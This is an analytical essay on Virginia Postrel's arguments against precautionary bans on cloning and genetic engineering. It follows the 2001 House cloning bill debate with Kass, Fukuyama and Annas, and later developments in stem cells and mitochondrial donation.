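# Virginia Postrel's case against precautionary limits on biotechnology, and its use in arguments about AI

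## Postrel's idea of dynamism and the precautionary principle

Virginia Postrel is an American writer on technology, commerce and culture. She began as a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, edited the libertarian magazine Reason through the 1990s, and later wrote columns for the New York Times and The Atlantic. Jon Hersey, in *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency*, also credits her with four books and the 2011 Bastiat Prize, an award for journalism in defence of a free society. Between 1997 and 2005 she wrote repeatedly against proposals to ban human cloning, limit stem cell research and restrict genetic engineering. Those arguments have found new readers because writers on AI policy now borrow from her, including Helen Toner (2025) in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*.

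Postrel's biotechnology articles draw on a general theory of how societies learn, which she set out in her first book, *The Future and Its Enemies*, published in November 1998.

### Dynamism and stasis

Postrel opens the first chapter of *The Future and Its Enemies* with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate programme Crossfire. The producers had put Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against biotechnology and much other new technology, on the left, and the conservative columnist Pat Buchanan on the right. The two men spent the programme agreeing that the new economy was frightening and that the government should restrain it. Postrel concluded that the division that mattered was now between people who welcome an unplanned future and people who dread it, rather than between left and right.

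Dynamism is Postrel's name for a society that leaves the future open in this way. She describes it as "not just change but evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". Many people try many things on their own judgement; customers, rivals and critics find the faults; and later attempts build on whatever survives. Nobody has to agree on an overall direction. The opposite ideal is stasis, a society that stays stable or is steered from the centre, and Postrel calls its supporters stasists.

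Some stasists are reactionaries, who want to restore or keep a way of life. Buchanan missed the settled Washington parish of his childhood, and the environmentalist E. F. Schumacher admired peasant villages. Others are technocrats, who accept change as long as someone controls it, and who like plans, commissions and national standards. The book contrasts the rules each group wants with those dynamists want (p. 112, reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2021). Reactionaries want rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control its outcome, and dynamists want rules that let people "find better ways of doing things".

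Postrel thinks reactionaries can hold back biotechnology by using the institutions that technocrats build. Reactionaries seldom win outright, because few Americans want to give up modern medicine or go back to subsistence farming. But technocrats create agencies, licences and review boards, which can stop new technology. Postrel describes Rifkin using environmental impact statements to block genetic engineering. In 1986 Al Gore, then a senator, called for a commission on genetic engineering on the ground that "we" were unprepared for the ethical choices ahead. Postrel objects to the "we" because it presumes that the whole country must come to one conclusion about each use of the technology, and that a panel of experts is the way to get there.

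The scheme's main weakness is that it is very broad. It puts the Unabomber, Ross Perot, Gore and New York's hairdressing regulators on the same side. Someone can be a dynamist about shops, software and most of medicine and still think that one particular experiment is too dangerous to run. Calling that person a stasist doesn't help us decide whether they are right.

### The five dynamist rules

Dynamists accept some kinds of rules, and Postrel spends a chapter of the book explaining which. She adapted the chapter for her own magazine, Reason, as *The Bonds of Life*, which lists five features of dynamist rules.

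1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. When the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state wanted him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, skills from the kind of hairdressing that his precision cuts had replaced. The regulators thought this was common sense. Sassoon knew more about his trade than they did, and the test left no room for what he knew.

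2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container holds chainsaws as easily as Barbie dolls, and it goes from train to lorry to ship without anyone unpacking it. Contract law is similar in dealing only with a party A and a party B, whoever they happen to be.

3. They permit commitments that are credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable. Postrel takes her example from the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. A man with a button-making machine and a friend with sales contacts agree to split the proceeds 60–40, but in Lima neither can hold the other to the deal over the long term. The friend goes into business with a relative instead, and the relative makes worse buttons.

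4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Shoppers turned down a paper towel that did not fit ordinary racks, and a ready-to-drink coffee that they could not microwave in its container. The rule also has a harder side, since nobody may run experiments while "insulated from the effects of failure".

5. They set up a framework within which people can make competing, more specific rules. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were overfishing and sometimes fighting over the best spots. Their cooperative experimented for more than a decade and arrived at a rota that gives every boat two turns a year at each location. National law did not design the rota; it only allowed the cooperative to make one.

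Postrel's dynamism leaves room for strict rules. A university, for example, can impose whatever code it likes, because students who dislike the code can go elsewhere. Postrel opposes imposing one detailed rule on everybody, because then people who dislike it have nowhere else to go, and nobody finds out how the alternative would have worked.

Postrel's five rules cover harm to bystanders less thoroughly. A bad haircut affects the person who asked for it, but other experiments, if they fail, would mostly harm people who never agreed to take part. The fourth rule keeps experimenters from avoiding their own losses, but none of the five directly addresses this kind of harm to others, which the precautionary principle exists to prevent.

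### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm is real, but people disagree about what the principle requires. In the magazine Regulation (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein placed its versions on a continuum, from weak ones that no reasonable person could object to, to strong ones that would mean rethinking regulation altogether.

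The usual example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. It applies only when the threatened damage is grave and the remedy is worth its cost.

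The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which a group of mostly environmental organisations drew up in Wisconsin, has no such limits. It calls for precaution whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity.

The precautionary principle has most of its effect by shifting the burden of proof to the maker. With the same inconclusive evidence, a new product stays on sale if the regulator has to prove harm but stays off the market if the maker has to prove safety. The bioethicist George Annas, who favours the principle, made this point in an interview for Reason's *Precautionary Tale*: "whoever has the burden of proof loses".

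Postrel describes such a case in her first chapter. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed a moratorium on most silicone-gel breast implants, leaving them available essentially only to women who had had mastectomies and agreed to join long-term studies. The agency's commissioner, David Kessler, said he did not have to show that the implants were unsafe, because the law "requires a positive demonstration of safety". Postrel replied that there was no scientific evidence that they caused serious illness. She also thought Kessler had treated cosmetic surgery as having no benefit, which would make even the smallest risk unacceptable.

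Later events complicated both Postrel's and Kessler's positions. The FDA let silicone implants back onto the general market in 2006, and in 2011 it reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, which had hardly come up in the 1992 dispute. Some harms appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can prove safety beforehand, but also a reason to want the long-term studies that Kessler demanded.

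The article in Reason makes the first of these points in its strongest form, arguing that nobody can prove a new plastic will never interact with any metabolic pathway in any plant, animal or microbe, so demanding proof of safety amounts to banning anything new. This is a fair objection to the strictest reading of Wingspread. It is weaker against a rule that asks for reasonable evidence, such as a drug trial of finite size, and most real licensing systems work that way.

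Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, also rejects the strong form, but for a different reason. He thinks it "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing carries risks too. For example, spraying pesticides may harm birds, and not spraying may leave people to die of malaria, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. Postrel, by contrast, worries that precaution leads in a definite direction, towards keeping things as they are. I think the two complaints are compatible, because in practice people apply the rule to the risks of a new product and forget to apply it to the risks of delaying it.

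Postrel attacks the reasoning behind the precautionary principle, above all the demand that people with new ideas justify them in advance, but she does not seem to attack the principle by name. Reason published *Precautionary Tale* in 1999, while she was editor, but Ronald Bailey, the magazine's science correspondent, wrote it. The phrase does not appear in the introduction or first chapter of her book, in the chapter on rules as Reason printed it, or in five articles on biotechnology that she published between 1997 and 2005. This may be partly because the principle was still new to the United States. In 2001, Michael Pollan described it in *The Year In Ideas* as a European idea that had "just begun making inroads in America".

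### Anticipation and resilience

Postrel took her terms for the dispute from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with risk. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the "capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". He gave forbidding the sale of a drug as an example of anticipation, and an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases as an example of resilience. Too much anticipation can weaken resilience.

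Postrel quotes this passage in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (Forbes ASAP, 1997), an essay about why Silicon Valley overtook Boston as the centre of the computer industry, not about biotechnology. She writes that people in Boston prepare for winter because it comes every year, buying boots and planning for school snow days, while Californians learn to cope after earthquakes, which come without warning. She finds the same habits in business. Interleaf, a Massachusetts software company, had an outstanding electronic publishing system in the mid-1980s but delayed it for a year to remove the bugs. Around that time, Frame Technology, from San Jose, released a rival product and began taking Interleaf's market.

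Postrel sees a place for anticipation as well as resilience. Anticipation "is good at eliminating known risks", and it suits a firm like Fidelity, which looks after people's savings. But she argues that it works badly when the world changes quickly and unexpectedly, leading to overcaution, as at Interleaf, or to overconfident planning. For the second, she cites Charles Ferguson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who reported in 1988 that most experts expected American microelectronics to fall permanently behind within ten years unless industry and government changed course. The experts had not imagined an industry built on microprocessors, software and networks.

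The earthquake comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, but engineers know that one will come, and building codes are a plain case of anticipation. Coping afterwards could not help the 42 people killed when a stretch of double-deck motorway collapsed in the 1989 Bay Area earthquake.

Failure also did fairly little damage in the business examples, a point Postrel does not dwell on. A company that ships a buggy program can ship a better one. Even when a company goes under, its staff and money become available for other uses. Forbes ASAP explicitly says that resilience protects careers and the regional economy, not each firm. This works as long as no failure is large enough to bring down the whole economy. In the introduction to her book, Postrel asks whether we see mistakes as "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". She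 treats this as a question about outlook, but for any particular technology it is at least partly a question of fact, and the answer for cloning may not apply to other technologies.

### How cloning works

All the cloning in these debates relies on one technique, nucleus transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg cell, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. A chemical or electrical stimulus then starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryo has almost the same genes as the donor of the body cell. The difference is in the mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and have their own DNA. Most of that DNA comes from the egg.

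Dolly the sheep made the technique famous. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced her birth in February 1997. She was the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell, taken from the udder of a six-year-old ewe. Many biologists had believed that an adult cell was too specialised to develop into a new animal. The team made 277 reconstructed eggs, which yielded 29 embryos fit to transfer into surrogate ewes and one live lamb. Such a low success rate gave even people with no moral objection to cloning a strong reason not to try it on a human baby.

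In November 1998, the same month Postrel's book came out, James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin reported the first lasting cultures of human embryonic stem cells. These cells come from an embryo about five days old, a hollow ball of perhaps one or two hundred cells. The stem cells can keep dividing in a dish and can turn into any tissue in the body, so researchers hoped to grow replacements for damaged nerves, heart muscle or insulin-producing cells. Most of the moral objection to the research is based on the fact that removing the stem cells destroys the embryo.

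Together, the two discoveries give nucleus transfer two different uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a womb in the hope of producing a baby. In therapeutic cloning, researchers instead keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and then take stem cells from it. These cells match the patient's genes, so the immune system should be less likely to reject the tissue. Both uses begin with the same laboratory work, so a law against the technique itself stops both, as the cloning bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2001 would have done.

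## Her arguments against banning cloning and genetic engineering

### The bill and the petition

In 2001 Postrel wrote three articles against a proposal in Congress to make human cloning a crime, whatever its purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* on 31 July by 265 votes to 162. Sixty-three Democrats voted for the bill and 19 Republicans against it, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The bill would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by nucleus transfer, whether for research or for a pregnancy. Anyone who did so, tried to or took part would have faced up to ten years in prison, as would anyone who knowingly shipped, received or imported a cloned embryo or "any product derived from such embryo". The import ban would have kept out treatments that researchers had made legally in Britain. Offenders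 who made money from the crime would also have owed a civil penalty of at least $1 million. Postrel left out that condition when she wrote that scientists faced ten years in prison and $1 million fines.

That August the writer Michael Lind forwarded Postrel an email asking for signatures to a petition in favour of the ban. The lead signatories unsurprisingly included Jeremy Rifkin, but also William Kristol, a conservative publisher, and Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist. Unz (2001), in *The Forgotten Cloning Debate*, also writes that the three circulated it together. The text survives on the website of Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends as *Anti-Cloning Initiative*. Its signatories object to cloning an embryo as a "resource" for experiments, and they fear that a market in human eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment and surgery. They also condemn patents on embryos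 and oppose any "commercial eugenics movement". Postrel asked people from several disciplines to answer the petition, and published their answers with her own introduction in Reason as *Criminalizing Science* (2001).

### The burden of proof

During the uproar over Dolly in 1997, George Annas said he wanted scientists "to show us why society needs this" before they were allowed to go ahead. This standard is stricter than the Wingspread Statement's, which concerns only safety. Annas's rule could block even a perfectly safe technique if nobody had shown a need for it.

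Postrel answered that year, in Reason's *Fatalist Attraction*, that medical advances are never sought by society as a whole but by individual people, usually because they or their children are ill. She remembered Herbie, a colleague in a bookstore twenty years earlier, who died of cystic fibrosis in his twenties, which was then old for someone with the disease. The best hope at the time was a prenatal test that would let parents abort affected fetuses. By 1997 researchers hoped to cure children with the disease through gene therapy, and friends of hers whose 16-month-old son had just been diagnosed were optimistic. "There are no Herbies on Crossfire," she wrote. Viewers saw ethicists arguing with scientists, but not the patients whom a delay would harm.

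Postrel also answered critics who called the new techniques unnatural by arguing that disease and early death are natural and the cures are artificial. Insulin treatment for diabetes, for example, is highly unnatural and was not available until the 1920s.

The harm to patients is real, but cystic fibrosis is an awkward example to use against Annas. He made his demand in an argument about cloning people, and neither Herbie nor the little boy needed human cloning. When he later turned the demand into a legal proposal, it was fairly narrow. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) invoke the precautionary principle and reason that the only way to shift the burden of proof is to outlaw the activity, so that its supporters have to change the law first. But their draft treaty would forbid only starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. Countries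 could still allow therapeutic cloning, and the treaty would not cover gene therapy on a patient's own body cells.

Her argument is stronger against the House bill, which would have stopped research meant to help the sick. Even there, the loss is hard to estimate, as she partly admitted. In Reason's *Don't Impede Medical Progress*, written in late 2001, she described the first announced cloning of a human embryo, by the company Advanced Cell Technology. It took 71 eggs to get one success, and the best embryo died at six cells, far too early to yield stem cells. She added that therapeutic cloning might be impractical as a treatment because eggs are hard to obtain. Her main opponent, the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, thought that adult stem cells would probably do the same job. Anyone who rejects speculative harms as grounds for a ban should also discount speculative cures when arguing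 against it.

### Who decides

On Fox News, Kristol defended the ban as a way to avoid a "brave new world". In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a world state manufactures children in laboratories and keeps its citizens content with drugs. Postrel thought Kristol had misread the book. She argued in *Ancients Arise to Challenge Modern Science* (2001) that the horror depends on the government's control of reproduction, so it cannot happen where individuals choose for themselves. By her reasoning, a state that imprisons people over how they treat disease or conceive children is closer to Huxley's world state than any fertility clinic is. She likewise argued that the crimes people remember as eugenics were forced sterilisation and mass murder by governments, and that the petitioners were the ones who now wanted the state to rule on private family decisions.

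In *The Ethics of Cloning*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kass (2001) reads the novel differently. He thinks people could reach the same debased condition by freely choosing health, comfort and pleasure, with "no need for World Controllers". Once some parents can select smarter or healthier babies, others will feel they must do the same, much as some parents now plan from birth for a place at Harvard. The petition's phrase "commercial eugenics" is closer to this worry than to forced sterilisation, so Postrel's reply about governments only partly answers the petition.

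In *The clone wars*, a 2002 debate with the biotechnology advocate Gregory Stock on Reason's website, Fukuyama cited sex selection in Asia as a case of this kind. Cheap ultrasound scans and abortion had led to 117 boys for every 100 girls in China, and at one point 122 in South Korea. Each couple's choice made sense to that couple, but together these choices left a generation with too many young men who could not marry. Stock replied that sex selection was already illegal in China and that the government's one-child policy had made the imbalance worse. Fukuyama answered that Korea had enforced its law and brought the ratio much closer to even. Stock then argued that Korea's experience proved governments can wait to act until a problem appears.

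Fukuyama has the stronger argument on the point that matters for Postrel. Parents did a great deal of harm without direction from any central authority, and a government then reduced it. Stock may be right about timing, but a better sex ratio does not help the men born in the worst years.

Fukuyama's deeper objection is about human nature. He holds that people have equal rights because they are alike in the ways that matter, and he fears that genetic engineering could split them into different biological kinds, some with grounds to claim superiority. But nucleus transfer copies the genes of someone who already exists, so it could not create such a split by itself. In the debate he asked for strict regulation rather than bans on "wide swaths of future technology", which seems inconsistent with his signature on a petition for a bill that would have sent researchers to prison.

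Kass appeals first to repugnance. "Revulsion is not an argument," he concedes, and people have calmly accepted some things that once disgusted them. Still, he believes disgust sometimes expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Almost no one could give a complete argument against incest between consenting adults, for example, yet few people think the taboo is therefore baseless. But Kass offers no way to tell wise disgust from disgust that fades. In 1971 he published an article whose title asked whether in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, meant "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn". By 2001 most Americans regarded IVF as ordinary medicine.

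Kass's objection about the child is much stronger. Postrel writes about parents and patients choosing, but the child would bear the risk of a botched cloning and has no choice. Kass reported that fewer than two or three per cent of attempts to clone animals succeeded, and that many of the survivors were ill: cloned cows often had heart and lung problems, and cloned mice grew obese. Researchers could make human cloning safe only by trying it on children, so he concluded that "we cannot ethically even get to know" whether it is feasible. His objection challenges the trial and error central to dynamism, because in this case the trials themselves would be wrong.

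No child consents to being conceived, by any method. The lack of consent matters for cloning because the expected injuries are so bad, so the objection would weaken if cloning became as safe as IVF. Postrel agreed with Kass about the physical danger. Kass would still object to safe cloning because the child would have to live with "a genotype that has already lived" and with parents who expect the child to repeat that earlier life. Postrel answers that the child would be a not-quite-identical twin of an older person, and that parents have always had children for bad reasons.

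### Prohibition, regulation and the moratorium

Postrel objected to the bill's form as well as its aim. Following Lind, she distinguished regulation from prohibition. The FDA can change its rules as evidence comes in, but the bill's provisions, she wrote, "could not be revised as more information became available or risks changed".

Taken literally, Postrel's complaint is wrong, because Congress can amend its own statutes. Kass said of the ban that if it proved a mistake "it could later be reversed". The House also agreed by voice vote to an amendment requiring its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to report within four years on whether the ban needed changing, according to the *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress*. But nobody would have had to act on the report. The House Judiciary Committee had already rejected a firmer safeguard, according to its report on the bill, *Human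 Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001*. Representative Adam Schiff proposed banning only cloning meant to start a pregnancy, with the ban to lapse after five years, and lost by 19 votes to 11. Postrel's complaint does hold in a weaker form, because the bill that passed the House would have stayed in force until Congress voted to change it, and in the meantime no American laboratory could have legally done the research most likely to change anyone's mind.

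She also said the banned procedures "harm no one". Whether that is true depends on whether an embryo is a person. Postrel thinks a clump of a hundred cells, with no organs and no consciousness, cannot be one, and says most Americans agree. Someone who believes the embryo is a person will think the procedure kills somebody, and majority opinion gives them no reason to change their mind.

In 2001, Postrel called cloning a baby "dangerous and unethical" given what was then known, because of the high risk of serious birth defects, and wrote that there were "good arguments for establishing a temporary moratorium on reproductive cloning". A panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, took a similar position a few weeks later. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the panel wanted an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, to be reviewed within five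 years, and wanted research on cloned embryos to continue. So Postrel will accept a restriction before anyone has been hurt if the danger is grave and well supported by evidence, and if the restriction is temporary and limited to that danger.

She opposed a ban on the underlying technique. She argued that almost any science could serve evil purposes, and that laboratories that study cells are not set up to deliver fertility treatment. Kass replied that a narrower ban would be hard to enforce. Researchers could stockpile cloned embryos without outsiders knowing. Moving an embryo into a womb is simple compared with making one, and it would happen under medical confidentiality. Once a woman was pregnant, no government would force her to have an abortion, and few people would want to see her or her doctor punished after the birth. So the law, he argued, had to stop cloning at its first step,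 making the embryo. The House Judiciary Committee adopted this reasoning in its report, in places almost word for word.

"He may be right about that," Postrel wrote. To her, the question was how many people Congress would "let suffer and die" to prevent the birth of a few cloned humans. In her account, the two sides agree about the facts but disagree about how to weigh helping sick patients against preventing the birth of cloned children.

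Postrel may have conceded too much. Annas and his colleagues wanted to make cloning a baby an international crime, but they did not think this required a ban on research. They suggested that a country that allowed therapeutic cloning could forbid anyone to freeze a cloned embryo and forbid fertility doctors to make or possess one. Cloned embryos would then have to be used within days, and the people with the skill to implant one would be breaking the law merely by having it. In the House, Representative James Greenwood proposed a similar compromise, with registration for researchers, but members passed the bill without it. Nobody can be sure such rules would have worked. But Kass defended his own ban by saying that a law can curb much mischief even if some people break it, and he did not apply the same reasoning to a narrower ban.

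### Gradual change

Postrel's most general argument is that societies absorb new medicine gradually. Over the past century, she wrote, life expectancy had doubled worldwide and childbirth was no longer dangerous for mother and infant. These changes transformed human life, but people hardly remark on them because they came so slowly. Similarly, more than two decades after the first "test-tube baby", children conceived through IVF were everywhere, their parents loved them, and society had changed little. She saw no reason why genetic medicine should be different.

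Kass described the same process and found it alarming. He argued that because the new powers arrive "piecemeal, one at a time", each with some attractive medical use, no one ever decides whether to go where they lead. He complained that in the four years after Dolly, the public's tone on human cloning had moved from "Yuck" to "Why not?". He wanted to use cloning as a rare chance to make that choice deliberately.

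Familiarity alone proves little, since people can get used to bad things. IVF is better evidence, because anyone can see how the children turned out. But IVF went well, and another of Postrel's examples went less smoothly. In 1997 she mentioned oestrogen as an easy way for women to refuse the natural course of ageing. Five years later the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped its test of oestrogen combined with progestin early because more of the women taking it were developing breast cancer. Doctors had by then prescribed hormones after menopause for decades, so learning by experience worked, but it was slow and took an organised trial.

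Gradualism depends on Stock's assumption that reproductive technologies "are not like nuclear weapons", which can kill huge numbers of bystanders at once. He said societies could therefore proceed step by step and respond to problems as they arise. That seems right for cloning, where an early failure would be terrible for one family but would not spread. Fukuyama replied that changes to inherited genes might do damage that appears only decades later, in people who could not undo it. If so, many more parents could have made the same choice before anyone knew it was a bad one.

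### The left-right alliance

The petition seemed to support the thesis of *The Future and Its Enemies* that fear of an open future unites people who otherwise agree on little. In October 2001 Postrel said she preferred a collection of separate replies over a counter-petition, because separate replies left room for different views. By April 2002 she had founded a network called the Franklin Society, and Nick Gillespie (2002), her successor as editor of Reason, was publicising a petition for therapeutic cloning on an internet mailing list.

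In *Criminalizing Science*, a 2005 column for Forbes, Postrel argued that the secular left, rather than its religious conservative allies, was "the long-term threat to genetic research". She described Canada, where therapeutic cloning carried up to ten years in prison and it was also a crime to alter inheritable genes, pay a surrogate mother, or pay egg donors more than their expenses. Religious conservatives, she argued, object to the destruction of embryos, which scientists might find a way to avoid. She thought no technical fix would satisfy the secular left, because its objections are to tampering with genes at all, to commerce in medicine, or to treatments that the rich will get first.

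Canada's law was broad, banning the creation of a human clone "by using any technique", while American bills named nucleus transfer. But one country is weak evidence, and Britain, which is hardly more religious than Canada, had explicitly permitted therapeutic cloning in 2001. The column also leaves out the opponents who had worried her most four years earlier. She had called Kristol and Fukuyama pillars of the "more-or-less secular" intellectual right. Kass, who was not on the left either, insisted that his case was about designing children and had nothing to do with abortion. No new way of making stem cells would have satisfied him on that point.

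The left's side of the alliance was also weaker than it looked in 2001. For *Sins of Petition*, in The American Prospect, a reporter telephoned the left-wing signatories of Rifkin's statement and found that several were backing away from it. Two could not remember signing it. The historian Howard Zinn asked for an explanation of the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing. Large organisations such as the Sierra Club and Planned Parenthood had stayed out of the matter. But other signatories meant what they had signed, and *Strange Clonefellows*, in the Washington Examiner, counted 21 House members with strong pro-choice records who had voted for the ban.

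Knowing who belongs to a coalition helps predict what it will ask for next, but it isn't evidence about whether its members are right, and Postrel sometimes writes as though it were. The best example is the argument about eggs. Rifkin and others on the left warned that therapies based on cloning would need eggs from enormous numbers of women, each of whom would face the risks of hormone treatment, as the Center for Genetics and Society (2002) noted. This is a concrete claim about injury to identifiable people, and the 71 eggs at Advanced Cell Technology support it. Postrel mentioned the shortage of eggs as a practical obstacle. In 2005 she quoted a German feminist who objected to egg donation on principle, and complained that Canada's limits on payment would stifle research. She did not discuss the medical risk to the donors.

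Postrel shows that precaution can do harm, that much of this harm falls on sick people, and that a rule like Annas's doesn't count it. To show that the House bill would do more harm than good, she would also have needed some idea of how likely therapeutic cloning was to work, how long an American ban would delay it while British laboratories continued, and how many births of damaged children a narrower law would fail to prevent. Neither she nor Kass offered such estimates, and in 2001 nobody had the evidence to make good ones.

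## What happened to cloning, stem cells and gene editing afterwards

### The cloning bill and the rules that applied instead

The House passed the cloning bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it, and the bill made even less progress in 2005 and 2007. Bills that would have banned only cloned babies also failed, including one the House rejected in 2007 by 213 votes to 204. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted cloned babies, but each side in effect preferred no law to the other's because, as The New Atlantis tells it, they could not agree about research. Opponents of the narrower bills called them "clone-and-kill" laws, because a researcher who may not implant a cloned embryo can only freeze it or destroy it.

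The United States therefore still has no federal law against cloning a baby. In a 1998 letter the FDA claimed authority over such cloning and said it would refuse any application because of unresolved safety questions. It sent the letter only to the boards that review research at institutes and medical centres, and did nothing further.

Congress and the White House had more effect through funding. Since 1995 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed funding for work on embryonic stem cells, but only for cell lines that already existed, and he later vetoed two bills that would have lifted the limit. Barack Obama lifted it in 2009, though his administration still refused to fund work on stem cells from cloned embryos. By the mid-2010s seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned it only for producing children,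 and more than half had no law on the subject. Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, including therapeutic cloning.

This patchwork is closer to the competing rules that Postrel favours than to what the House intended. It also gave researchers a reasonable chance to show that therapeutic cloning worked, since it was legal in Britain and in most American states, and they could seek state or private money.

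### Stem cells without cloning

In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported the first stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from women under pressure to donate. Rifkin had warned of this harm to donors.

In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University found a way to do without eggs. They listed 24 genes that seemed to matter in embryonic stem cells, inserted them into mouse skin cells, and removed them one at a time to find out which were necessary. Four were enough to return a skin cell to a state much like that of an embryonic stem cell. The next year Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's in Wisconsin each did the same with human cells. The method produces cells that match the patient, as therapeutic cloning was supposed to, and it destroys no embryo. Ian Wilmut, who had led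 the team that cloned Dolly, announced that he was giving up human nucleus transfer for the new technique.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then few researchers still needed them. Publicly funded laboratories in California couldn't use the cells because Mitalipov had paid egg donors up to $5,000, and California forbade such payments for research.

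Postrel's caution about therapeutic cloning in 2001 has held up well. She warned in Reason that the shortage of eggs might make it impractical, and suggested that it might prove more useful for studying how cells develop. She was also right in 2005, when she guessed that scientists might find a way around the religious objection to destroying embryos. Kass was right that doctors could do without cloning, but he had expected adult stem cells to take its place. Yamanaka instead turned ordinary skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells.

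So the House bill would probably have done patients little harm, since nobody has yet developed a treatment from cloned embryos. But no one could have known that in 2001, and the research also helped Yamanaka. Dolly had proved that an egg can reset an adult nucleus, which gave him reason to think the reset was possible, and he used work on embryonic stem cells to choose which genes to try.

The treatments have been slow to arrive. In 2025 the company Vertex reported that ten of twelve people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Postrel had used this treatment as an example in 2001, but she hoped cloning would spare patients a lifetime of drugs to suppress the immune system. The cells in the trial were not the patients' own, so participants needed those drugs, and one died of meningitis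 while taking them. In early 2026 Japan conditionally approved two treatments made from reprogrammed cells, one for Parkinson's disease and one for heart failure, after trials with fewer than ten patients each. The makers may sell them for a limited time while collecting better evidence, which splits the burden of proof between maker and regulator.

Gene therapy has still not cured cystic fibrosis, which killed Postrel's friend Herbie. But a combination of three drugs, which the FDA approved in 2019, now helps most patients.

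### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and the United States

Mitochondrial donation is a better test of Postrel's argument than therapeutic cloning, because doctors can already use it and two fairly similar countries have treated it in opposite ways. About one child in 5,000 inherits faults in the mitochondrial DNA from the mother that can cause severe disease, often in the heart, muscles or brain. In the version called pronuclear transfer, doctors fertilise the mother's egg, take out the nuclear DNA, and put it into a donor's fertilised egg from which they have removed the nuclear DNA. The method is related to cloning, but the child has two genetic parents, plus a small amount of DNA from the donor.

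Britain legalised the treatment in 2015. Its fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. The regulator decides on each patient separately. A woman qualifies only if she is unlikely to benefit from embryo testing, in which doctors select embryos with few or no faulty mitochondria.

In July 2025 the clinic published its results in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025), which reported eight live births among 22 women who had started treatment. All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. According to Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment*, doctors could detect no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. The other three had levels of up to 20%, and these faults cause symptoms at about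 80%. Three children had early health problems: brief startles that stopped without treatment, a urinary infection, and high blood fats together with an abnormal heart rhythm. The doctors doubt that the procedure caused these problems, because they would expect it to affect all the children similarly. With only eight children to go on, that is little more than a reasonable guess. The oldest was only a little over two, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* pointed out.

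Costa-Borges and Wells write in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (2026) that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the method prevents disease. One reason is that the mother's mitochondria can multiply again. In a 2023 trial among infertile couples, led by Nuno Costa-Borges, the mother's mitochondrial DNA made up less than 1% of the total in one embryo but 30 to 60% in the child at birth.

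Elsewhere, clinics sell the technique to older women as a way of rejuvenating their eggs, a use that British law does not allow. Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, summarises an investigation by *Nature* that found a Kyiv clinic selling packages from $7,400. There is very little evidence that the treatment helps. The 2023 trial had 25 participants and no control group, and six of the women gave birth; in a 2019 study, only one woman in 30 did. This is a problem for dynamism, which relies on customers to notice what fails. A woman who has a baby after paying for the treatment can't tell whether she would have had one anyway, and perhaps nobody is monitoring the child's health.

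Congress has blocked the technique in the United States since 2015 through a rider, a condition attached to the FDA's annual budget. A clinic needs the FDA's permission to begin a trial, and the rider bars the agency from spending money even to receive an application that involves a heritable genetic change. The bill that the House passed in June 2026 for the 2027 budget contains the same provision (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Some American work moved abroad. John Zhang, a New York doctor, carried out the transfer that led to the first such baby, born in 2016, and had the embryo implanted in Mexico.

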